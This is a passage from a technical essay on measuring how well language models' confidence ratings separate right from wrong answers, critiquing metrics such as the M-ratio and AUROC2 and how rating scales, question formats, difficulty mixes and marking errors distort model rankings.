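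Irregular limits also lowered the M-ratio. On the scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of ratings were still multiples of five. On the scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the range the prompt allowed. Even cutting the top of the usual scale from 100 to 97 lowered every model's M-ratio by 0.02. Dai takes all this as evidence that the ratings partly reflect which numbers were common in the training text. Token probabilities from two of the models also support this, since multiples of five held more than 92% of the probability among the five most likely tokens on the 0–100 scale.

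For comparing models, a change in their order matters more. The order was the same on all five scales that started at 0, but Qwen3-235B fell from third place to fifth on the 60–100 scale. Comparing models on different scales would also be a mistake, because Gemini, with 0.79 on the 0–20 scale, would rank ahead of Qwen3-235B, with 0.78 on the 0–100 scale.

Few of the questions used for these M-ratios had exactly two possible answers, and Cacioli argues that the M-ratio is not well defined without a two-way choice. The correction for skill also seems to have had very little effect. Dividing each reported meta-d′ by its M-ratio recovers d′, which on the 0–100 scale is between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%, so the M-ratio here is roughly meta-d′ divided by two.

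On the 0–100 scale, the models rank in the same order by AUROC as by M-ratio, though AUROC doesn't correct for skill either. Dai reports AUROC only for that scale, so the evidence that the 0–20 scale improves sensitivity comes from meta-d′ and the M-ratio. Expected calibration error was also lowest on the 0–20 scale for every model (GPT-5.2's fell from 0.08 to 0.05), but it measures calibration rather than sensitivity.

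Part of the pattern may also come from how Dai calculated meta-d′. Dai rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and counted those above a fixed cut-off, 0.9 or 0.95, as high. Only the top rating exceeds 0.9 on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, while both 19 and 20 do on the 0–20 scale. A model that habitually answers 95 would be counted as highly confident on the 0–100 scale at the 0.9 cut-off, but not on the 60–100 scale, where 95 becomes 0.875. Since stricter cut-offs lower the M-ratio in people, some of the poor results on the 0–5 and 60–100 scales could come from the cut-off. The cut-off less easily explains the gap between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales, because 0.9 falls at nearly the same relative point on both.

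### Cutting scores into levels

The standard fit for meta-d′ uses counts, so researchers must first group ratings from 0 to 100, or probabilities, into levels. They can use the same cut-points for every system, as Dai did, or use each system's own quantiles so that every system has about the same share of answers at each level. Cacioli used quantiles to divide each model's token probabilities into eight equal groups.

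Fixed cut-offs make the results depend again on each model's habit of high or low confidence. If only ratings above 90 on the 0–100 scale count as high, GPT-5.2's most common rating of 95 is high and LLaMA-4's most common rating of 90 is low. Raising the cut-off to 95 makes both low.

Quantiles remove the habit, but they can miss the ratings that carry the most information. Imagine two models that each answer 1,000 two-choice questions without response bias and get 800 right. Each uses only three ratings:

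| Model and rating | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model P, 95 | 400 | 60 |
| Model P, 90 | 360 | 110 |
| Model P, 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Model Q, 100 | 440 | 50 |
| Model Q, 95 | 320 | 135 |
| Model Q, 85 | 40 | 15 |

Model P's rare low ratings are a useful warning, since 43% of those answers are wrong. Model Q's low ratings are less useful, but it separates "sure" from "very sure" better than Model P does. Both have a d′ of 1.68. Reducing the ratings to high and low and fitting meta-d′ exactly, as in the earlier worked example, gives these M-ratios:

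| What counts as high | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more for both models | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Roughly the top half of each model's own ratings | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Model P looks far better at the fixed cut-point, but Model Q looks better when each model's ratings are split at their own median. Both results are valid, and each describes how well the models separate right from wrong answers at one boundary. The fixed cut-point has the further weakness that lowering all of Model Q's ratings by six points, to 94, 89 and 79, would raise its M-ratio from 0.32 to 0.75 without changing the information in the ratings. Keeping all three levels avoids choosing a boundary and gives an AUROC2 of 0.62 for Model P and 0.65 for Model Q, a much smaller gap than either cut-point suggests.

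The choice of cut-points may matter less in human data. Shekhar and Rahnev divided their continuous scale into six levels of equal width, then repeated the analysis with six quantiles, and got virtually the same results. The participants did have different habits, and *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) identifies one who leaned towards low ratings and another who leaned towards high ones. However, Shekhar and Rahnev were checking which model of confidence fitted the ratings best, so their result does not show that each person would keep the same rank.

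Language models' ratings also have so many ties that they often can't be divided into quantiles. If 68% of Gemini's ratings are exactly 100, every cut-point above the 32nd percentile falls on the same number. A program that tries to make eight equal groups will then either merge groups or split tied answers arbitrarily. Splitting them is worse, because it treats identical ratings as different.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

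Token probabilities avoid most of these ties. Cacioli takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of its answer and averages over the tokens:

average log-probability = (1/L) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. The average is a continuous score, but it measures fluency as well as confidence, as Cacioli acknowledges. A model that is certain of the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", which lowers the score of either wording without any doubt about the city.

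A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities for the same answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which tested five models, found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. A gap in the averages is a difference in bias and doesn't show which signal better separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence may also be missing because a reply contains no usable rating.

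The evidence is mixed on whether token probability or stated confidence is the better signal. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions. A score based on the probabilities for the answer's first token reached an average AUROC of 0.82, against 0.70 for stated confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found the reverse with Qwen3-32B on four classification data sets, where stated confidence beat token probability by about 4 AUROC points. But token probability was 1 point ahead on a different score, the average accuracy of the answers that remain as a user discards more and more of the least confident ones. Even with one model and one set of answers, the better signal depended on the score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports the same kind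 of reversal and describes earlier studies that disagreed in this way.

The two signals can be combined. When a model writes "95", it also gives some probability to other digits, such as an 8 in place of the 9. The study of Qwen3-32B used those probabilities to turn the stated number into a continuous estimate. The share of ratings on the five most common values fell from 92% to 1%, and AUROC rose by 0.9 points over the plain stated number. The small gain suggests that ties had lowered this model's AUROC only slightly. Ties mattered more for setting a threshold. To get at least 98% accuracy on the remaining answers, a user had to reject 28% of answers with the combined signal and 40% without the finer steps.

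These results make it unsafe to compare one model's stated confidence with another's token probabilities. In *The First Token Knows*, the choice of signal changed AUROC by 0.12 on average, nearly as much as the 0.14 gap between the best and worst of Dai's six models. A study that used token probabilities for one model and stated confidence for the other could report a gap of that size between two models that monitor themselves equally well.

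The M-ratio also depends on how confidence is measured. Suppose a model chooses between "positive" and "negative" by picking the more probable token, and a researcher uses that token's probability as its confidence. The same quantity then determines both the answer and the confidence, with no noise in between. This is almost the definition of an ideal observer, so the M-ratio should be close to 1 as long as the evidence roughly follows the two normal curves. Confidence stated as a number also has to pass through a reporting step, so comparing a model measured this way with one measured by token probability would penalise the first for a step that the second skips.

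Some companies do not reveal token probabilities to outside users. A comparison that includes their models has to use stated confidence for every model, even where better information is available for some.

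## Tasks with more than two possible answers

The M-ratio depends on a table with two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers. Calculating d′, c and the ideal observer's dividing line requires the hit and false-alarm rates from such a table.

Most tests of language models do not have a two-choice design. Questions in MMLU, one of the benchmarks that Dai used, have four options. A researcher could count how often a model picks option B when B is right, but B means something different in every question, so no single scale of evidence runs from "not B" to "B". TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, is even further from a two-choice design because the model can write any answer.

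Psychologists rarely face this problem because they usually build their own tasks. Rahnev used only two-choice data in his assessment because most measures of metacognition apply only to such tasks. The program released in *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) calculates all 17 measures he compared, and it accepts exactly two kinds of stimulus and two kinds of response. Some AI researchers have applied such programs to other tests by using the two categories that every marked test has, "correct" and "incorrect".

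### Using "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories

Suppose a language model answers 3,000 trivia questions, and a researcher sorts its confidence into eight levels. The program requires two kinds of stimulus, so the researcher enters "incorrect" and "correct". It also requires a two-way answer, so the researcher treats the top four levels as the answer "correct" and the bottom four as "incorrect", and uses the distance from the middle of the scale as the confidence rating.

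The hit rate H is now the share of right answers with confidence above the middle cut-off, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers with confidence above it. The program still calculates d′ as z(H) − z(F), but this d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well the model knows trivia. Meta-d′ is supposed to measure that same separation, and it comes from the other cut-offs in the same table of confidence by correctness.

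If confidence follows two normal curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, z(H) − z(F) equals the distance between the curves at every cut-off. An ideal observer with that d′ would produce exactly these ratings, so meta-d′ equals d′ and the M-ratio is 1. A model whose curves are 0.5 standard deviations apart has an AUROC2 of 0.64, and one whose curves are 2.5 apart has an AUROC2 of 0.96. Both have an M-ratio of 1, although the first model's self-monitoring is poor and the second's is excellent.

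The ratio moves away from 1 when the curves have different widths. Plotting z(H) against z(F) for every cut-off then gives a straight line:

z(H) = a + s × z(F)

The slope s is the spread of confidence among wrong answers divided by the spread among right answers. The intercept a is the value of z(H) at the cut-off that half of the wrong answers exceed. Subtracting z(F) from both sides gives

z(H) − z(F) = a + (s − 1) × z(F)

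When s is not 1, the result depends on the cut-off. Suppose two models have the same AUROC2, which is Φ(a/√(1 + s²)) for such curves. Each model's d′ comes from a middle cut-off that half of its wrong answers exceed. Its meta-d′ comes from a second cut-off, which is either strict (16% of wrong answers exceed it) or lenient (84% do).

| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Slope s | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Intercept a | 1.28 | 1.56 |
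| AUROC2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| d′ at the middle cut-off | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| z(H) − z(F) at the strict cut-off | 1.48 | 1.36 |
| z(H) − z(F) at the lenient cut-off | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| Ratio, strict cut-off | 1.16 | 0.87 |
| Ratio, lenient cut-off | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Ratio from the standard fit, strict cut-off | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| Ratio from the standard fit, lenient cut-off | 0.53 | 1.42 |

Model V looks like the better self-monitor with the strict cut-off, and Model W with the lenient one. The last two rows come from Maniscalco and Lau's fitting procedure, which uses only the spread of ratings within each half of the scale. Its results do not exactly equal z(H) − z(F), but the order of the models still reverses with the cut-off, and the gaps between them are wider.

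Giving the program the true slope would not fix the ratio, because d′ and meta-d′ would then describe the same straight line and the ratio would return to 1 for every model.

Fleming and Lau's objection to applying the d′ formula to confidence and correctness also holds for tasks with more than two possible answers. Kunimoto's a′, an early measure of self-monitoring, is calculated this way, and Rahnev cites work by Evans and Azzopardi showing that a′ depends strongly on response bias.

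### Where the problem appears in AI studies

Cacioli calculated M-ratios for four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using open trivia questions and token probabilities as confidence. He withdrew them in the second version of the paper, dated July 2026, explaining that the procedure forces the ratio towards 1 and that any remaining deviation reflects unequal widths. Consistent with this, the rank correlation between the models' M-ratios and their slopes was 0.95 in his data. Four models alone would be weak evidence, but there is also an algebraic reason to expect a link.

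The slopes were far enough from 1 to matter, ranging from 0.81 for Mistral-7B to 1.18 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. These two models therefore closely resemble Models V and W. Their AUROC2 scores were also similar, at 0.86 and 0.84. On a second set of questions, the slopes ranged more widely, from 0.64 to 1.24. When Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with another measure, the models' order reversed.

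An earlier paper, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, April 2026), used the same kind of calculation but drew a different lesson from it. It tested one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 3,000 trivia questions in a 16-bit format and a quantised format, which stores the model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory. Ranking four subject areas by M-ratio gave unrelated orders in the two formats (rank correlation 0.00), while ranking them by AUROC2 gave identical orders (1.00).

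The fourth column below is the distance between two equal-width curves that would produce the reported AUROC2, calculated as √2 × z(AUROC2).

| Subject | Format | AUROC2 | Distance implied by AUROC2 | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | Compressed | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Arts | 16-bit | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 1.54 |
| History | Compressed | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
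| History | 16-bit | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Geography | Compressed | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Geography | 16-bit | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Science | Compressed | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 1.35 |
| Science | 16-bit | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 1.44 |

The reported d′ is always within 0.11 of the distance implied by AUROC2, which contains no information about skill at trivia. It also doesn't follow accuracy. In the 16-bit format, the model got 70% of science questions and 65% of arts questions right, but its d′ was lower for science. So d′ is almost certainly a second measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers.

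Cacioli attributes the reshuffled M-ratios to quantisation, which he says shifts d′ by different amounts in different subjects. A simpler explanation is that d′ and meta-d′ are imprecise estimates of nearly the same thing, so their ratio changes sharply whenever one comes out high and the other low. The estimates are certainly imprecise. On science questions, meta-d′ was only about 0.55 in each of two differently trained versions of the model, and the 95% interval for the difference between them ran from −0.46 to 0.42.

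Cacioli chose science for extra training because an earlier analysis gave it the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects, 0.79. The training did not improve meta-d′, and all four preregistered predictions failed. In the 16-bit format used to evaluate the training, science had an M-ratio of 1.44 before any training, which would suggest that the model had no problem there. Yet science had the lowest AUROC2 in both formats.

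It is harder to tell how Dai calculated d′ in the study of rating scales. Dai describes d′ as the model's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. If taken literally, this is the relabelled d′, and the M-ratio would then compare two values calculated from the same table.

But the numbers in the paper and its appendix do not fit that account. The d′ implied by the reported scores was about 2 for every model on the 0–100 scale, and it stays between about 1.8 and 2.1 on the other scales and on each question set. If d′ came from confidence, it should vary with AUROC, which was 0.74 for Qwen3-30B and 0.88 for GPT-5.2. With equal-width curves, those AUROCs would imply d′ values of about 0.9 and 1.7.

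Accuracy doesn't explain the constant d′ either. On MMLU, Qwen3-30B got 72% right and GPT-5.2 got 85%. The usual signal-detection formula for choosing among four options converts these scores to d′ values of about 1.6 and 2.1, but the reported figures imply 2.0 and 2.1. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-30B got 58% right, but its implied d′ was still 1.9.

Dai's list of public materials includes the paper, its LaTeX source and its figures but no analysis code, so it is unclear where the constant came from, and we cannot conclude that Dai made the same mistake as Cacioli. Still, these M-ratios are not evidence about metacognitive efficiency, because their denominator hardly changes between 58% and 85% accuracy and so cannot correct for skill.

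### The case for relabelling with caution

Servajean and Servajean are more permissive. They write that researchers can apply meta-d′ to open-ended questions by relabelling the responses as correct or incorrect, though some of the measure's assumptions may then be untenable. They advise caution when comparing conditions that differ in skill or bias. Their view has some merit, since real two-choice tasks also violate the assumptions to some degree, and researchers don't abandon the M-ratio for that reason alone.

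However, when the procedure splits the confidence scale in half, the ratio contains no information about efficiency even if every assumption about the curves holds, so interpreting it cautiously is not enough.

Their wording also fits a better procedure, which calculates d′ from accuracy. It treats the test as an unbiased two-choice task, with the share of correct answers as the hit rate and the share of wrong answers as the false-alarm rate, so d′ equals 2 × z(accuracy). Meta-d′ comes from the confidence ratings as usual. Because the two measures now have different sources, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is no longer forced to 1.

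Accuracy of 50% means no skill on a two-choice task but considerable skill on a four-option or open question. Yet at 50% accuracy this d′ is zero and the ratio is undefined, and below 50% d′ is negative. Two of the four models in Cacioli's trivia test were right only 43% of the time by his original marking.

Even when accuracy is above 50%, the M-ratio depends on the number of options. The two systems described earlier, which know 40% and 80% of the answers and guess the rest, had M-ratios of 2.03 and 1.30 on true-or-false questions. With four options, they guess right less often, and their accuracies fall to 55% and 85%. Their M-ratios rise to 10.6 and 1.75, although neither system's knowledge or self-monitoring has changed.

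This version of relabelling therefore makes sense only for systems that answer the same questions with nearly equal accuracy, well above 50%. Such systems hardly need a correction for skill, and comparing them with AUROC2 would require fewer assumptions.

### Converting questions to two choices

Researchers can rewrite the questions to get a meaningful M-ratio. One way is to show the model each question with a proposed answer, which is correct half of the time, and ask whether that answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers are then the two kinds of stimulus, and d′ measures how well the model tells them apart.

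Judging an answer is a different task from producing one, and switching to judgment does not affect all models equally. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found that models judging proposed answers are more suggestible about claims they know little about. It also notes that confidence obtained by asking whether an answer is correct tends to be too high. A weak model would therefore probably say "true" too often. The M-ratio is supposed to allow for such a bias, but a bias that varies from question to question acts like an unsteady criterion and lowers d′ and possibly meta-d′.

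False statements may range from absurd to nearly right, so the evidence for them could be more spread out than the evidence for true statements. This unequal spread would distort the M-ratio, but wouldn't make it meaningless as relabelling does. A researcher can at least measure both spreads here in the way Maniscalco recommends, by changing the share of true statements or the penalty for each kind of error. Every model should be given the same false statements, because drawing them from each model's own mistakes would give each model a different test.

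Pairwise choice avoids part of the problem with widths. The model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, and the two kinds of stimulus are "right answer first" and "right answer second". If the choice depends on the difference between the evidence for the two answers, swapping their positions reverses the sign of the difference but leaves its spread the same. The two curves then have equal widths even if the evidence for right and wrong answers differs in spread. This supports Servajean and Servajean's remark that researchers consider the equal-width assumption easier to defend for such tasks. The assumption can still fail if the model treats the two positions differently, so the order should be random.

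Reducing four options to two also removes errors. In the usual model of multiple choice, each option produces its own evidence, the evidence for the right option is d′ higher on average, and the system picks the option with the most evidence. If the researcher keeps the right option and one of the three wrong options at random, accuracy changes as follows.

| d′ between a right and a wrong option | Accuracy, four options | Accuracy, two options | Wrong answers per 1,000, four options | Wrong answers per 1,000, two options |
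|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 76% | 448 | 240 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 86% | 298 | 144 |
| 2 | 82% | 92% | 177 | 79 |

The d′ calculated from hits and false alarms in the two-option task is √2 times the value in the first column. The number of errors falls by about half, which is most of a problem for strong models because they already make few errors. Keeping the most tempting wrong option would help, but that option should not be chosen based on the errors of one of the tested models.

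Even in a two-choice task, a model may consider more than two possibilities. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) simulated observers that weighed more possibilities than the experimenter had in mind. As the number of possibilities rose, accuracy stayed the same but confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, so metacognitive efficiency fell. A language model choosing between two suggested causes of an illness could similarly reserve some probability for a third. If one model considers more alternatives than another, it may get a lower M-ratio for that reason alone.

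Changing the format can also change which questions a model gets right. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) put the same questions about audio recordings to five commercial models in multiple-choice and open form. In 19% of cases a model succeeded only with the options, and in 6% only without them. It succeeded in both forms in 21% of cases and failed in both in 15%. In the remaining cases, the open answer was partly right. On one question about summarising a recording, all five models answered correctly in open form, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the options. An M-ratio from converted questions therefore describes self-monitoring on those questions, and a developer whose product writes free text would need separate evidence about self-monitoring in that format.

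A researcher can also build a two-choice task from scratch instead of converting an existing test. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, a program deletes "the" from a random half of the sentences, and the model has to detect whether a word is missing. In another, the model classifies each sentence as coming from speech or writing. These tasks have thousands of items and don't need invented wrong answers, but they test much narrower skills than MMLU or TriviaQA.

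### Keeping the original questions

Signal detection theory can be extended to more than two options. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) does this for experiments in which a stimulus appears at one of several locations or not at all. The model separates the ability to detect the stimulus from a preference for one location by giving each location its own dimension of evidence and its own criterion. A similar approach could separate a language model's knowledge from a tendency to choose option A.

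A signal-detection model of four-option multiple-choice questions would supply a d′, but an efficiency score would also require a rule for how an ideal observer turns the evidence for all four options into confidence. That rule would rest on further assumptions, for example that the wrong options are equally tempting and independent of one another. Many test writers break the first of these assumptions by deliberately including one option that is nearly right. The model doesn't apply to free-text questions, because they have no fixed list of options.

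AUROC2, the correlations between confidence and correctness, and the gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers need no type 1 decision, only a confidence rating and a mark for each question. They work on any test but do not correct for skill. Rahnev's corrected versions cannot supply that correction on tasks with more than two answers, because they divide by, or subtract, the score that signal detection theory predicts from d′ and c. Cacioli instead chose a measure based on information theory, which adjusts for the share of correct answers but not for how hard the model's errors are to detect.

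## How the question set and the marking change the ranking

All the measures described so far require correct marking, and most work best when the questions are about equally hard. Perception experiments nearly meet both conditions, but tests of language models often do not, and failing either one can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Easy and hard questions in one test

Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, describe an extreme case in which a person judges visual patterns, half of them invisible and half perfectly clear. She guesses on the invisible ones and gets 50% right, gets all the clear ones right, and scores 75% overall. If she gives low confidence to every invisible pattern and high confidence to every clear one, none of her wrong answers will have high confidence. She will look like an excellent self-monitor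 only because she noticed whether she could see each pattern, even though her confidence can't distinguish her correct guesses from her wrong ones.

If a language model tends to fail on questions about medieval bishops and succeed on questions about capital cities, it could rate its confidence by topic. Its ratings would then be higher on average for correct answers, even if it never checked individual answers.

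Suppose a two-choice test has equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and two unbiased models give high confidence to every easy question and low confidence to every hard one. The meta-d′ values come from the same exact fit as in the earlier two-rating examples.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions right | 60% | 96% |
| Easy questions right | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy overall | 75% | 97% |
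| Correct answers rated high | 60% | 51% |
| Wrong answers rated high | 20% | 33% |
| AUROC2 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| d′ | 1.35 | 3.76 |
| meta-d′ | 1.72 | 0.72 |
| M-ratio | 1.28 | 0.19 |

Within the hard questions or the easy ones alone, each model's AUROC2 is 0.50, because it gives every question in that group the same rating. Across the whole test, the weaker model appears better than an ideal observer and the stronger one appears very poor. Both follow the same rule, but the questions vary widely in difficulty for the weaker model and very little for the stronger one.

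Rahnev and Fleming measured a milder form of this effect in 31 people who judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. A program adjusted the contrast throughout to keep accuracy near 71%. The researchers compared each person's score on all 500 trials with their score on the roughly 122 trials at the contrast they had seen most often. The two sets had similar d′ values, but on the full set the M-ratio was 0.18 higher and AUROC2 was 0.03 higher. Random subsets of equal size gave much the same result, so the number of trials does not explain the difference.

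The M-ratio also rose more in people who had seen more varied contrasts (correlation 0.42). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rise is measured from the M-ratio on the single contrast, which was lower in those people (correlation −0.58).

Noise in confidence may add to the effect on the M-ratio. Earlier experiments by Bang and colleagues suggest that mixing contrasts makes the evidence more variable, which lowers d′ more than meta-d′ and so raises the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′). In a correction, Rahnev and Fleming say that this mechanism helps explain the rise in the M-ratio and M-diff but not the rise in AUROC2 or meta-d′.

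An increase of 0.18 is about as large as the gap the human data imply between systems with d′ values of 1 and 3. The effect could be larger for language models, because a benchmark with both trivial and nearly impossible questions has a much wider range of difficulty than a program produces by adjusting contrast in small steps.

A user deciding which answers to check may not care whether low confidence reflects the question or the answer, since the warning is useful in both cases. But a warning that reflects only the question's difficulty is no longer useful if all of that user's questions are hard. It is also a poor basis for comparing models, because the score then depends on how widely the test's difficulty varies for each model.

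Rahnev and Fleming recommend calculating the score separately at each level of difficulty and averaging the results. Trivia questions have no contrast setting, so their difficulty has to be measured another way. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of confidence in African languages, includes a difficulty score based on how the other models in the study did. This keeps a model's own mistakes out of the difficulty score, though a question that is hard for other models may be easy for the one being tested.

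### Near misses

A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to detect. Cacioli suggests that a weak model gives many plainly wrong answers, which tend to come with low confidence. A strong model no longer makes those mistakes, so its remaining errors are near misses, on which it had good reason to be confident.

The two-curve model of signal detection theory predicts that right and wrong answers become easier to separate as skill increases. As d′ rises from 1 to 3, an unbiased system's wrong answers move closer to the dividing line, from an average of 0.64 standard deviations away to 0.44, while its right answers move further from it. The near-miss argument, which predicts the opposite, applies when some questions still mislead more skilled systems.

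Suppose a test of 1,000 questions contains 60 traps, in which a common misconception makes a wrong answer look right. Two models get all 60 wrong. The weaker model makes 240 other errors and the stronger one makes 20. Both give high confidence to 80% of their right answers, 70% of their trap errors and 15% of their other errors. The weaker model therefore gives high confidence to 26% of its wrong answers, and the stronger model to 56%. The weaker model has the higher AUROC2 score, 0.77 against 0.62, although both give high confidence at the same rate for each kind of answer.

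To test the argument, a researcher needs to measure how detectable each error is without relying on the model's confidence. People who have not seen the confidence ratings could grade every wrong answer by how close it is to the right one. If near misses explain the gap, they should make up a larger share of the stronger model's errors, and the gap should disappear when the researcher compares errors of the same grade. If the gap remains, the stronger model probably does monitor itself less well. Looking at the questions that both models get wrong would also help, although the answer key is probably wrong for some of them.

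The closest evidence comes from models that check other models' work. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how often checkers reject wrong solutions, using only problems that every solver sometimes got wrong. The checkers caught fewer of the stronger solvers' errors. Weak solvers tended to contradict themselves, while strong solvers often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. This supports the idea that better models make subtler errors, but a model judging its own answer may have information that an outside checker lacks.

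Petrova, Burden and Wynne report in *MetaLoop* that highly accurate models routinely approve their own errors, and that accuracy did not predict metacognition across 12 frontier models. The first result would occur if the errors were near misses, but also if the models approved every answer.

### The Cacioli study and its two versions

Cacioli's study of trivia questions shows how much conclusions about skill and self-monitoring can depend on the measure. It tested four open models released in 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0.

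That makes 224,000 answers to only 8,000 different questions. The main comparisons use only temperature 1.0. Cacioli preregistered his hypotheses for three of the models and added Gemma-2 later.

The first version ranked the models by M-ratio. Cacioli's summary of it gives Mistral the lowest metacognitive efficiency and describes Gemma-2 as close to optimal. AUROC2 put the models in exactly the opposite order, which he took as a sign that the two scores measure different things. The second version dropped the M-ratio because open questions do not involve a two-way choice. Its replacement was an information measure, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. These are the second version's results:

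| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information measure, TriviaQA | Information measure, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.7% | 0.328 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3 base | 42.8% | 0.292 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 54.3% | 0.276 | 0.192 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.0% | 0.143 | 0.108 |

Mistral moved from last place to first, and Gemma-2 from first to last. On TriviaQA, the new ranking was the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Cacioli writes that the order was the same on Natural Questions, but the two Llama-3 models swapped places there.

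A perfect correlation among four models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four items in random order will be in exact reverse order one time in 24. The accuracies of Mistral and the Llama-3 base model also differed by only 0.1 percentage points, or about five questions, so marking a few answers differently could have changed the correlation. The more than twofold range of scores on TriviaQA depends on Gemma-2, since the other three models scored between 0.276 and 0.328.

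Cacioli was cautious about the result and offered the near-miss argument as a simpler explanation. He thought the argument applied less to another of his findings. If a user keeps only the half of the answers in which the model is most confident, accuracy rises by 28 points for Mistral (to 70.7%) and by 17 points for Gemma-2 (to 77.4%). Each gain compares a model with itself, so differences in accuracy between models should matter less. But near misses would reduce Gemma-2's gain too, because confident errors stay in the half the user keeps.

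The marking is another reason for caution, because it can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Cacioli used a program that accepted a reply if it matched a listed answer exactly or was at least 85% similar to one. The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in the reply and the listed answer. "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 against "Paris", so the program would mark it wrong. "Henry VII" scores 0.95 against "Henry VIII", so the program would accept it even though it names a different king.

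A marking program like this puts wordy models at a disadvantage and can create a gap in measured accuracy between equally accurate models. If two models each answered 60% of the questions correctly, but the program marked 10% of one model's correct answers and 30% of the other's as wrong, their measured accuracies would be 54% and 42%.

Cacioli does not report checking the marks against human judgement, and the study includes only four models. It is therefore weak evidence that more accurate models monitor themselves less well.

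The second version also compared subject areas. Confidence was most informative for arts and literature in all four models. It was least informative for science and technology in three of them and for geography in Gemma-2.

| Subject | Mistral | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 instruct | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 0.337 | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.194 |
| History and politics | 0.308 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 0.127 |
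| Geography | 0.315 | 0.260 | 0.248 | 0.065 |
| Science and technology | 0.286 | 0.240 | 0.162 | 0.084 |

The size of the gaps between models depends on the subject. Llama-3 instruct scored nearly four times as high as Gemma-2 in geography but less than twice as high in arts and literature, so a test with more geography would make Gemma-2 look worse. The order of the models was the same in all four subjects, but this does not confirm the ranking, because the same program marked every subject and comparing subjects cannot reveal an error that affects all of them.

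### How marking errors change the scores

When a marker rejects a correct answer, its confidence rating is counted with those of the wrong answers. Correct answers often have high ratings, so the model appears to be confidently wrong. This lowers both its measured accuracy and its measured self-monitoring.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Both give high confidence to 80% of their correct answers and 30% of their wrong ones. The first writes short replies, and the marker wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. The second writes long replies, and the marker wrongly rejects 30%. The last column makes one change, assuming that the second model gave high confidence to only 40% of its rejected correct answers, but still to 80% of its correct answers overall.

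| | True values, both models | Short replies | Long replies | Long replies, missed answers less confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 67% | 49% | 49% |
| High ratings among answers marked right | 80% | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| High ratings among answers marked wrong | 30% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| AUROC2 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

If the marker misses correct answers in long replies, the model that writes them looks worse at self-monitoring when the misses are unrelated to its confidence, and better when the missed answers tend to have low confidence.

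Correct answers that the marking program wrongly rejects may well have lower confidence scores in Cacioli's data. His confidence score falls when a model could word its answer in several ways, and the program is most likely to reject wordy answers. These marking errors lower a model's accuracy and raise its self-monitoring score, so they can produce an inverse relationship between the two on their own.

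Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived the effect of marking errors that are unrelated to confidence. Their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC2 = ½ + (R + W − 1) × (true AUROC2 − ½)

where R is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and W is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. For the model with long replies, R is 1 and W is 300/510, or 0.59, which gives the 0.65 in the table.

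Santilli and colleagues conclude that such errors do not favour any one method of measuring confidence, as long as the marker is better than chance. That holds when several methods are tested on one model's answers, because R and W are then the same for every method, but not when models are compared, because R and W can differ between models even with the same marker.

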